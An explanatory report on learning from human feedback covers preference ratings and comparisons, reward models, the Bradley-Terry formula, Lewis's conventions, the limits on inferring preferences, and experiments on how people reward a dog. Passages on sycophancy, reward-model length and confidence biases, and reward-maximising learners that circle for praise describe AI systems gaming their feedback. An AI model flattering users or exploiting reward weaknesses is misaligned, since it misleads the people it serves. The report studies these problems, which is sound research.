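# Whether human preference judgements can provide a shared basis for learning from feedback

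## How ratings and comparisons train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare or score the outputs, a second model learns to predict these judgements, and training then adjusts the first model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. It became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022.

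Raters, whom many sources call annotators or labellers, judge a model's outputs, and each verdict is called a preference judgement. It usually takes one of two forms. A rating is a score for a single output on a fixed scale. A pairwise comparison is a choice of the better of two outputs to the same prompt, the text a user types in. RLHF pools thousands of these judgements, from people who have mostly never met, and treats them all as evidence about a single quality, how good an output is. Whether they can serve as such evidence depends on what raters have in mind when they judge and on how the learner uses their judgements.

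### One prompt, two poems

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two commercial models' answers to the request "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." The first poem rhymes regularly and describes a goldfish who finds new joys every day although her bowl is small. The second rhymes loosely and jokes that the goldfish's three-second memory makes every lap of the bowl feel new. Neither poem is wrong, but suppose a developer wants a model that writes the better kind.

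The model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of human text. After pretraining alone, it continues whatever text it is given, and it answers a question only if the continuation happens to be an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, Meta's pretrained model, which was given a sentence to continue about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to other politicians, fragments of web pages and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Given the goldfish request, a pretrained model might write a poem, or it might write three more requests for poems.

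Developers show the model examples of prompts with good answers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which set the standard recipe, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors, who wrote many of these examples. The training set for this step had about 13,000 prompts. Training on the examples produces a first version of the policy, the rule by which a learner chooses its outputs. For a language model, the policy is the model itself.

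The policy writes two goldfish poems and a rater reads both. Lambert's pair came from two different companies, but in a training run both poems would normally come from the model in training or a close relative, because models write differently and judgements about a model's own kind of text are more useful for training it. The developer decides what to ask the rater. A rating might run from 1 for "very poor" to 5 for "excellent". A comparison might offer two buttons, five steps with a tie in the middle, or, as in Anthropic's early work, eight steps with no middle, so that the rater has to lean one way. Most developers then discard the degree of preference and keep only which poem won. Ratings can also be turned into comparisons. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under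 a chatbot's answer collect a rating with only two values.

If the rater picks the poem with the memory joke, the dataset entry contains only the prompt, the winner and the loser. Nobody can tell from that entry whether she liked the joke, disliked the other poem's neat rhymes or was in a hurry.

The third stage fits a reward model, which learns from preference judgements to score any output. Developers usually build it by altering a copy of the language model to produce a single number. Training then pushes the winning poem's score above the losing poem's, using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one output to the other. The reward model learns very little from a single pair, and Ouyang and colleagues used comparisons on 33,000 prompts. With enough comparisons, it can score a poem that no person has read.

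The reward model makes the last stage, reinforcement learning, affordable because it scores answers in place of human raters. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that the words in high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The rater's verdict on two goldfish poems now indirectly affects poems, and perhaps emails, that she will never see. Developers have to limit this process because the reward model only approximates what people want, and optimising the policy too hard for its scores makes the policy worse. They can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat the process.

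Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. The team that trained the model cautioned that the procedure had fitted it to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the team's own labellers and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

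### Why developers still ask people

Developers use preference judgements when a task has no single right answer, or when people can recognise a good answer but cannot list what makes it good. For example, a few lines of software can check whether every sentence in a poem about a goldfish starts with the letter g, but nobody knows how to write software that checks whether the poem is charming.

A second reason, which Lambert counts among the core intuitions behind the method, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. This seems plainly true of short poems, where someone who could write neither of two poems can still choose between them. It is less obvious for a long technical argument, because a rater who could not have written the argument may also be unable to follow it.

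As of 2026, human judgement is one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes RLHF from two newer kinds of training. One takes its reward from automatic checks, mostly in mathematics and programming, where software can compare an answer with a known solution. The other uses rubrics, which are lists of explicit requirements that an AI judge checks. A rubric for the goldfish prompt could ask whether the poem is short and whether the fish is optimistic. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but need preference data and can be opaque. Automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that software can check.

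An AI model can also choose between the two poems, sometimes guided by a set of written principles. Lambert estimates that a single human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, and over ten dollars for some prompts, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Human data tends to be noisy but have little bias, whereas AI data tends to be consistent but have biases that affect the whole dataset. Some research finds that sending the difficult cases to people and the rest to a model works best. How the leading companies divide the work is unknown.

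Developers still use people to judge model responses. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes training aimed at the values in a written constitution, but also reports using workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the training material for its Gemini models. Its cloud business also lets customers tune Gemini on their own pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* says this is for subjective preferences that are hard to define with specific labels. Companies also sell evaluations based on human comparisons. Arena, which grew out of a public website where users choose between anonymous models' answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026 by selling such evaluations.

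Smaller projects often do without new raters. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, keeps an RLHF stage but takes its rewards from an existing open reward model. It uses prompts from an older human-preference dataset but does not train on that dataset's human judgements. The reward model could not reliably detect whether an answer met complicated constraints, so the developers had to leave prompts of that type out of the stage.

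### What a thumbs-up means

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats feedback as communication from a person to a learner. The interface records a measurement, such as which button the person pressed, and the system then has to translate it into something that can update a reward model. The translation needs a code, a mapping from feedback signals to what they mean, such as "left button means better" or "thumbs-up means good".

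Codes like these are conventions, in a sense that the philosopher David Lewis made precise in 1969. Lewis began from coordination problems, situations in which people gain by matching their actions to one another's and could do so in more than one way. Driving is the stock example. It matters little whether everyone keeps to the left or to the right, and it matters a great deal that everyone picks the same side. A convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring problem of this kind, and it keeps itself going because nobody gains by departing from it alone. The full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces, concerns a regularity in how the members of a population behave in some recurring situation. The regularity is a convention if these things hold:

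- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers general conformity, so long as all the others, or all but one, conform;
- there is an incompatible regularity to which everyone would prefer general conformity on the same terms.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

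The thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer is a convention among the users who press it and the developers who process the presses. Users press it for answers they like, developers count it in an answer's favour, and both want the press to count as the user meant it. The thumbs-up could instead have meant "send this to somebody who can fix it", and developers would have learned just as much if everybody had used it that way. But if one user adopted that meaning alone today, developers would count her requests for fixes as approval.

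*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as still arguably the received view in philosophy, although critics have attacked nearly every part of it. Two of the criticisms apply to feedback buttons. Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, which is surely true of most people who press a thumbs-up. Others argue that some conventions are more arbitrary than others. A raised thumb already meant approval to many people before chatbots existed, so a code that reversed its meaning would have struggled to catch on. A developer with a left and a right button, however, could assign their meanings by tossing a coin.

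In an ordinary training run, the learner does not have to work out what a click means. Developers decide that in advance by writing software that records one option as preferred and the other as rejected. This record is useful only if the person clicking has a judgement to express.

### Three conditions for a shared basis

Preference judgements can give many raters and one learner a shared basis only if each rater has a judgement to give, all the raters answer the same question, and the learner interprets each answer as the rater meant it. A dataset that records only which option won each comparison does not show whether these conditions hold.

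A comparison can record a preference that the rater doesn't hold. If a waiter pours you two wines and asks which you prefer, you may name one even though you taste no difference, because he is waiting for an answer. Raters face the same situation whenever two outputs are nearly alike. Lambert gives a real case from ChatGPT, which offered a choice between two answers with almost the same content. A rater with no feeling for poetry is in the same position with the goldfish poems, and if the scale has no option for a tie, she has to favour one anyway.

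Hotel reviews show how the second condition fails. One guest gives five stars for the view and another gives two for the parking. Both are sincere, but the average of three and a half describes neither the view nor the parking. Raters who choose the "better" goldfish poem may similarly be judging its craft, its cheerfulness or how well it fits the request. Developers try to prevent this by naming a criterion, the quality raters should judge, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. OpenAI's instructions for the 2022 work included pages of explanation of what counted as helpful, truthful and harmless. Lambert still lists it as an open question whether raters follow such instructions or their own values.

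The third condition can fail even when every rater has a clear opinion and they all agree on the question. German schools give a 1 for the best work, so a visitor from Germany who loved her dinner might give it a 1 in an app where 5 is the top score. She has a firm opinion and has answered the question the app asked, but her rating lowers the restaurant's average. In training, a misreading can be harder to spot than a reversed scale. A rater who picks one of two answers has judged it better than the other, but both may be wrong, so a learner that took her choice to mean "this answer is correct" would misread it.

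## What a learner can infer from a comparison

A rater's choice between two answers does not vouch for either of them, but it is evidence about which one should get the higher score. The Bradley-Terry model turns that evidence into arithmetic. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

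The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the gap is 1, and 95% when the gap is 3.

The formula also works backwards. Suppose raters compare the two goldfish poems 100 times and prefer the one with the memory joke, A, 75 times. The odds in its favour are three to one, and the gap in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln 3, or about 1.10. A reward model reaches this value by minimising a loss, which for each comparison is

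loss = −ln P(winner preferred to loser)

If the two poems have equal scores, the loss is 0.69 per comparison. With a gap of 1.10 it is 0.29 for each of the 75 comparisons that A won and 1.39 for each of the 25 that it lost, which averages 0.56. A gap of 2 would reduce the loss on A's wins but raise it on A's defeats, and the average would go up to 0.63. No gap does better than 1.10. (If A had won all 100 comparisons, there would be no best gap, because every increase would lower the loss a little further.)

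In real datasets, a pair often has only one verdict, so the reward model has to estimate the odds that people would prefer one answer over the other from pairs with similar answers. Its estimate then depends heavily on which similarities it picks up.

### What the scores leave open

Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the poem data perfectly, and so do scores of 101.10 and 100. Adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the gaps between those scores, so no comparison can reveal the added number. A poem with a score of 5 therefore isn't necessarily better than an email with a score of 3.

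This does no harm for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, because the policy only chooses among answers to the prompt it is given. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that it can do a lot of harm in tasks that can end at different times. For example, if a robot in a maze gets −1 for every step until it reaches the exit, its best policy is to leave quickly. If 2 is added to every step's reward, the robot gets +1 per step, and its best policy is to stay in the maze forever. Yet if raters compare stretches of equal length by adding up the rewards in each, both versions predict the same choices.

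Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the scores. Raters differ in how reliably they pick the answer they value more, and researchers often model this by multiplying the gap between scores by a coefficient, β, which is high for careful raters and low for careless ones. A 75% preference for A fits a gap of 1.10 with β at 1, a gap of 0.55 with β at 2, or a gap of 11 with β at 0.1. The same 75% could therefore come from people who care a little and choose carefully, or from people who care a great deal and choose carelessly. It could also come from a group in which three quarters always prefer A, or from a rater whose answer changes from one day to the next.

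Rescaling the scores doesn't change which answer ranks first, but it can change the outcome of the reinforcement learning stage. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result of that stage under the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. Each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(strength × score), where "strength" is a setting for how hard training pushes towards high scores, and the results are divided by their total so that they add up to one. Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as doubling the strength.

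However, noise is useful, because a learner can estimate how much outcomes differ in value only because raters sometimes make mistakes, and make them more often when the difference is small. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe option worth nothing and a gamble with even chances of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking on average, but it would not be if the prize were 9. A rater who compares outcomes and never makes mistakes prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing with either prize, so a learner can infer only the order of the three outcomes from her choices.

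### Why the winner won

Suppose that in every pair the winning answer is both longer and more accurate than the loser, by one unit of each, and that it wins 75% of the time. A reward model might compute its score as

score = a × length + b × accuracy

The data then require only that the weights on accuracy and length satisfy a + b = 1.10. The model could give all the weight to accuracy or all of it to length. It could even give length a weight of 2.10 and accuracy a weight of −1, which would fit the choices just as well while counting accuracy against an answer. More pairs of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the sum but wouldn't show how to divide it. Pairs that compare a short accurate answer with a long inaccurate one can separate the two reasons.

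A preference between real answers can have far more than two reasons. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things a reward model reduces to a single number, along with the effects of the rater's culture and the interface.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for reasons why one answer was preferred to another in seven widely used preference datasets, without choosing candidate reasons in advance. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that captures its meaning and took the difference between the two answers in each pair. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that re-describes each input using only a few of its available features, here about 4 out of 32. They then used a language model to describe each feature in words, and a regression to estimate how much each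 feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

The first finding is that a dataset can measure people's preferences only about things on which the answers differ. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets both asked people to start conversations about their values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, and these differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in what they covered. A learner could therefore infer little from PRISM about the preferences that Community Alignment records.

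Some of the preferences were large. On LMArena, a public comparison site (now Arena), headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing the user's request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. A preference could also reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF.

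In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues thought this was probably because sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Since answers that mentioned sustainability also tended to wander off the subject, a reward model trained on these choices could mark down sustainability even where it is relevant, such as in answers about farming policy.

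Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, and they stress that their features correlate with raters' choices but may not cause them. A reward model can still learn these correlates. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs that most strongly showed raters' dislike of refusals, the accuracy of a reward model trained on the data rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing scores 25%. The model did about as well as before on everything else.

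A more direct test is to construct the pairs that training data tends to lack, as Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did for five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. For school mathematics problems, they generated wrong answers of about 184 words, correct ones of about 171 and padded correct ones of about 477. A reward model that tracked correctness would prefer the short and padded correct answers to the wrong ones equally often. The oldest model preferred the short correct answers to the wrong ones no more often than chance, but it usually preferred the padded ones. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards long answers, had the opposite bias and could rank a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. All five models also favoured confident answers, and putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer reduced their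 accuracy by 22.6% on average.

Length should still count for something. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers often contain more information, which explains some of the link between length and reward. It also reports that length and agreement with the user tend to occur together, and cites work in which a policy trained to exploit only one of these weaknesses in a reward model came to exploit the other as well. Fein and colleagues could largely remove the effects of length and hedging by deleting a single direction from a reward model's internal representation of an answer, but the same method did not work well for agreement.

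Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, which researchers call sycophancy, has the same structure as the length problem. When the user is right, the answer that agrees with her is also the accurate one, so only pairs in which she is wrong can show whether a rater prefers agreement or accuracy. Even in those pairs, raters may not favour the accurate answer. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of HH-RLHF by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o chatbot model because the model had become excessively flattering.

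Shapira and colleagues explain how a modest preference for agreement in the data can become a strong one in the policy. Suppose the starting policy agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and agreeing answers score 1.10 higher. By the formula above, training at strength 1 triples the odds of agreement, from 1:4 to 3:4, so the policy agrees 43% of the time. Training at strength 2 multiplies the odds by nine, and the policy agrees 69% of the time. A policy that almost never agreed before training would barely change. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, score gaps favouring agreement were common and shifted the policy's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

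An obvious remedy is to ask raters for their reasons. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* proposes collecting these alongside the choice, using the example of someone picking mushrooms. If she says she prefers one mushroom to another for its colour and shape, the learner gets the two features that mattered and a hint that weight, which she didn't mention, did not. However, people are not always good at explaining their choices. Some raters in Community Alignment wrote explanations, and Movva and colleagues found that 60% of these matched at least one of the four features their method had identified for the pair, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

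### The options behind a choice

The hint about weight depends on what the mushroom picker could have mentioned and didn't. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, build a general account of feedback on this idea. They treat a signal from a person as a choice from a set of options, made more or less well in the light of what the person wants. To interpret the signal, a learner needs the set of options and a "grounding function", which maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. The grounding function is a code in the sense of the previous section. The probability of choosing option c is then

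P(c) = e^(β × r(c)) / (the sum of e^(β × r(c′)) over every available option c′)

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for and β is again the person's reliability. If the options are two outputs and β is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

The learner can combine this probability with what it already believed. Suppose it thinks a rater is equally likely to value jokes or regular rhyme, and that either way she would pick the kind of poem she prefers 75% of the time. If she picks a joking poem over a rhymed one, the learner's confidence that she values jokes rises from 50% to 75%. A second such choice raises it to 90%. If β were zero, she would choose at random, and the learner should stay at 50% however many choices it saw.

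The account is most useful when nobody has listed the options. If somebody switches a robot off, she could have let it carry on, so she must have preferred a robot standing still to whatever it was about to do. If she tells it "Do not go into the water", it could comply by staying put, but if she had wanted that, she would have said so. Praise and punishment need the same care, because Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations. A thumbs-down on a decent answer may therefore come from a user who expected an excellent one, and a learner that treated it as a judgement of the answer alone would misread her.

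When the options behind a choice are unstated, a learner can be wrong about what they were. If a friend orders the soup and you don't know that the kitchen had run out of everything else, you will conclude that she likes soup. A pairwise comparison largely avoids this problem by showing both options. This is an advantage over most other kinds of feedback, even if the rater privately compares both answers with a third that she would have preferred.

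### Preferences and mistakes

All of these formulas assume that a person is more likely to choose what she values more. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer without that assumption. They model a person as a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her skill, bias and confusion. The learner sees only the behaviour and has to recover both parts.

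A learner can't infer what a rater wants from her choices alone. A rater who always picks the joking poem may like jokes and choose well. She may also hate jokes and reliably choose the opposite of what she wants, or want nothing and simply have a habit of picking joking poems. Each explanation predicts every choice she makes, and so would any other reward function if it were paired with a suitable planner, meaning a rule that turns rewards into choices. Watching her for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the learner can already predict her behaviour perfectly.

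A learner that prefers simpler explanations still can't rule out the one on which she hates jokes, however contrived it seems. "Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" shows this by measuring an explanation's simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The explanation that she wants nothing and just has these habits adds almost nothing to such a description, so it is among the simplest available. Reversing both what she wants and how she acts on it, so that she hates jokes but does the opposite of what she wants, adds only a couple of minus signs.

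They also argue, informally, that the explanation most of us would accept is probably longer than the empty one, since it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates. The formal results are limited too, because program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The results hold for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, which ordinary ones can.

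To infer preferences from choices, the learner needs an assumption about people that it does not get from observing them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that people must share some, because we routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes and often agree. One such assumption in the Bradley-Terry model is that the higher-scoring answer wins more often than not. This rules out the rater who hates jokes but picks them, so 75 wins in 100 again imply a score gap of 1.10, up to the choice of scale.

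This assumption seems reasonable for preference judgements, since developers ask raters to pick the better answer and most of them presumably try. It is less safe when many raters make mistakes in the same direction. If raters favour long answers, they may value the detail or they may mistake length for a sign of care, and their choices would look the same either way. A developer who trains a reward model on the assumption that mistakes are random will treat the whole effect as something people want. To treat part of it as error, the developer has to bring in a standard from outside the data, as Fein and colleagues do openly. They stipulate that a confident correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, then a confident wrong one, and they count departures from this order as bias.

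### Reward collected or distance from the best

Even a rater who makes no mistakes can answer a different question from the one the learner has in mind. This comes up when she compares segments, short stretches of behaviour from a longer task, which is how researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots. The usual assumption is that she prefers the segment with the higher partial return, meaning the sum of the rewards collected within it. Knox and colleagues suspected that people judge something else, how far the segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have predictable results, it is

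regret = best total available at the start − (reward within the segment + best total still available at its end)

In a simplified delivery game, a van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for picking up a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the game. The van is five moves away, so its best possible score is 45. In one segment it makes two moves away from the destination and picks up a coin, while in the other it makes two moves straight towards the destination.

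| Segment | Reward within it | Best total still available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away, with the coin | −1 | 43 | 3 |
| Towards the destination | −2 | 47 | 0 |

Under the formula at the start of this section, a rater who goes by partial return prefers the detour with 73% probability, while a rater who goes by regret prefers the direct route with 95% probability. A learner that assumes partial return but learns from the second rater will conclude that the two moves on the direct route were themselves worth more points than the detour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the consequences of this misreading.

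To find out which kind of rater is more common, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They taught them a delivery game of this sort, with the points expressed in dollars, and asked which of two segments they preferred. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these with an average loss of 0.57 and partial return with 0.62, while giving each segment an even chance would score 0.69. Regret therefore describes the preferences better, though neither describes them very well. Assuming regret also let a learner find near-optimal behaviour from fewer comparisons, although both assumptions led to such behaviour with enough data.

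A rater can judge regret, the distance from the best option, only if she can recognise the best option, and in a field she doesn't know well she may not. The choice between the two assumptions also matters less for chatbots than for robots. In most language-model training the rater compares single complete answers, and with only one step to judge, the two assumptions effectively coincide. They could differ again if raters start to judge long conversations or multi-step work by AI agents.

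### Training raters to fit the learner's model

Knox and colleagues responded to the mismatch by changing the learner's assumption, but researchers can also change how raters choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit whichever assumption the learner makes, without changing what those people want. The researchers again used the delivery game and taught every participant its rewards, so that each choice could be checked against a known answer. They steered separate groups towards partial return, towards regret or towards neither.

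In the first experiment, with about 40 people per group, the screen showed each segment's partial return or its regret next to the animation. Nobody told the raters to use the number, but their choices shifted clearly towards it in both groups. This shows only that people can be influenced, because a developer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward function and would not need raters.

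The second experiment is closer to something a developer could do. Raters learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback and then judged 50 pairs. The shift was again clear for both quantities, with only 10 people per group. The researchers repeated the training but tested people on a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards. Those who had learned partial return still applied it. Those who had learned regret judged no differently from untrained raters and reported more trouble concentrating, which the researchers attributed to the effort of calculating regret in an unfamiliar setting. The untrained raters' judgements were also already fairly close to regret, which left less room for improvement.

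The simplest intervention changed only the wording of the question "Which path do you prefer?" One group instead saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The first wording moved choices slightly towards partial return, and the second had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to direct people to a third quantity, the change in expected return, moved them significantly towards regret instead. Results from groups of nine or ten people can't establish much about wording in general, but they do show that designers need to test their guesses about how raters will understand a question. Raters may also adjust their answers unprompted once they believe they are teaching a system.

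When raters' choices conformed more closely to the preference model, the learned reward function was usually better, but not always. Raters who trained on partial return and stayed with the original game followed their instructions well, but the learner did worse with their choices than with those of untrained raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return, which leaves some differences between reward functions undetermined even when every rater applies it correctly.

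## Feedback as a message from a teacher

So far, this report has treated a rater's choice as evidence of what she values, regardless of what she wants the choice to achieve. But someone who praises a dog for walking round the flowerbed usually wants it to do the same tomorrow. If raters use feedback this way, a learner has to know how they expect their praise to affect its behaviour.

Someone who gives a dog a biscuit for good behaviour might expect the biscuit to work as an incentive, because the dog likes biscuits and will repeat whatever gets it one. Or they might expect it to work as information, showing the dog that it did the right thing. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) call these two uses reinforcement and communication, and describe a learner suited to each.

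### Two dogs on a garden path

The learner suited to reinforcement treats feedback as a quantity to maximise. It calculates the value of a move as

value = f₀ + γ × f₁ + γ² × f₂ + …

where f₀ is the feedback for the move itself and f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback it will collect afterwards if it behaves as profitably as it can. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later feedback count for less. The learner picks the move with the highest value.

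The learner suited to communication treats feedback as evidence of what the teacher wants. It considers every behaviour the teacher could be trying to teach, which are its possible targets, and updates its confidence in each by Bayes' rule:

P(target given the history) ∝ P(target) × P(feedback 1 given move 1 and target) × P(feedback 2 given move 2 and target) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a dog beside the front door can go in, turn back or step into the flowerbed, and thinks its owner is equally likely to want each of these. It expects praise 90% of the time for the right move and 10% for a wrong one. If it goes in and the owner praises it, its confidence that going in is right rises from 33% to 82%.

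When there is only one choice to make, the two learners behave alike, because praise for pressing a lever is both a reward for pressing it and a recommendation to press it. They can behave differently when one move leads to another and the learner can return to where it started.

In a simple example, a dog starts in the bottom left square of a three-by-three garden, and the house is in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four squares are flowerbed. The correct route is up, up, right, right. The dog's owner praises every step along the path towards the house and every step out of the flowerbed, and scolds the dog for anything else. Praise is worth +0.5 and a scolding −0.5.

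| Route | Praise | Scoldings | Total | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up, right, right | 4 | 0 | +2 | The dog is in the house and the day ends |
| Up, up, right, down, down, left | 4 | 2 | +1 | The dog is back at the start |

A dog that maximises reward earns more by circling three times than by going home. Discounting future rewards doesn't necessarily change its preference. With γ at 0.9, circling forever is worth 2.04 and going home 1.72. The dog prefers going home only if it discounts heavily. With γ at 0.5, for example, circling is worth 0.81 and going home 0.94. A dog that treats feedback as evidence has no reason to circle, because once it knows which moves are right, it learns nothing from further praise.

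Such a loop is called a positive reward cycle. An owner who expected her dog to maximise reward could remove the loop by rewarding the dog only when it reached the house, or by punishing it harshly enough in the flowerbed. Researchers can therefore check whether people leave these loops in their feedback to find out what kind of learner they have in mind.

Another advantage of treating feedback as evidence is that the learner can keep applying a lesson after the feedback ends. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing them after graduation, when the mentor no longer reads his work. A student who only wanted to maximise praise would stop once the praise stopped, just as an animal stops visiting a place that no longer has food.

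### How people train the dog

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, showed this garden to 39 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person watched 24 different cartoon dogs make one move each, which covered every possible move. Participants responded to each move on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. The researchers converted the responses to numbers from −1 to +1 and added up each person's numbers for the six moves of the loop.

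The average total was +1.20, and 36 of the 39 people gave a positive total. Only one person gave feedback in a pattern suited to a maximising learner. About nine in ten said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. This counts against the explanation that the others thought a scolding hurts a dog more than praise pleases it, which would have made the loop unattractive.

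However, people gave feedback in different ways. Seventeen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the communication account predicts. Another 17 rewarded any move that ended on the path, even one that took the dog away from the house, and the remaining five fitted neither pattern. Most of this second group had understood the task, since 12 of the 17 had mentioned going to the house when they described the goal beforehand. Perhaps they meant to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest later.

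This second group is a problem for both learners. A maximising dog could trot back and forth between two path squares and collect praise at every step. A dog that took praise to mean "that was the correct move" would conclude that walking away from the house was correct, when its trainer had meant only that the path was allowed. All 34 people used the same slider and the groups were equally large, so a learner that applied either code to all their feedback would have misread about half of them.

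In the second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days. The dog's moves were fixed in advance, but everybody believed it was responding to them at least a little. It improved over the first five days, behaved perfectly on the sixth and seventh, and walked the loop on the eighth. On the last day, 24 of the 37 still gave a positive total for the loop, with an average of +0.67. Their rewards for correct steps shrank as the dog improved but did not disappear.

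If the rewards kept shrinking, the loop's total might eventually stop being positive. To test this, Ho and colleagues ran a longer version for the 2019 paper, in which 41 people saw seven perfect days before the dog walked the loop. The average total fell to +0.19, which was indistinguishable from zero. This is the best evidence for the reinforcement account in the series, but it is weak because people still rewarded the intermediate steps, and anyone who wanted to discourage the loop could easily have made its total negative.

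The 2019 paper also addresses the objection that a slider mixing shocks and biscuits with words might have confused people. Of 40 people who could use only physical feedback, from a shock to a biscuit, 36 produced at least one positive cycle, as did 35 of 40 who could use only scolding and praise. People apparently use even physical rewards like biscuits to communicate with the dog.

In all these experiments the dog's moves were scripted, so nobody saw a learner exploit their feedback. The third set of experiments let people train six algorithms that did learn, four of which maximised feedback and two of which treated it as evidence. Each of the three versions had 180 people. Two versions showed a dog, which sometimes tried random moves in one but not in the other. The third showed a four-year-old boy named Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

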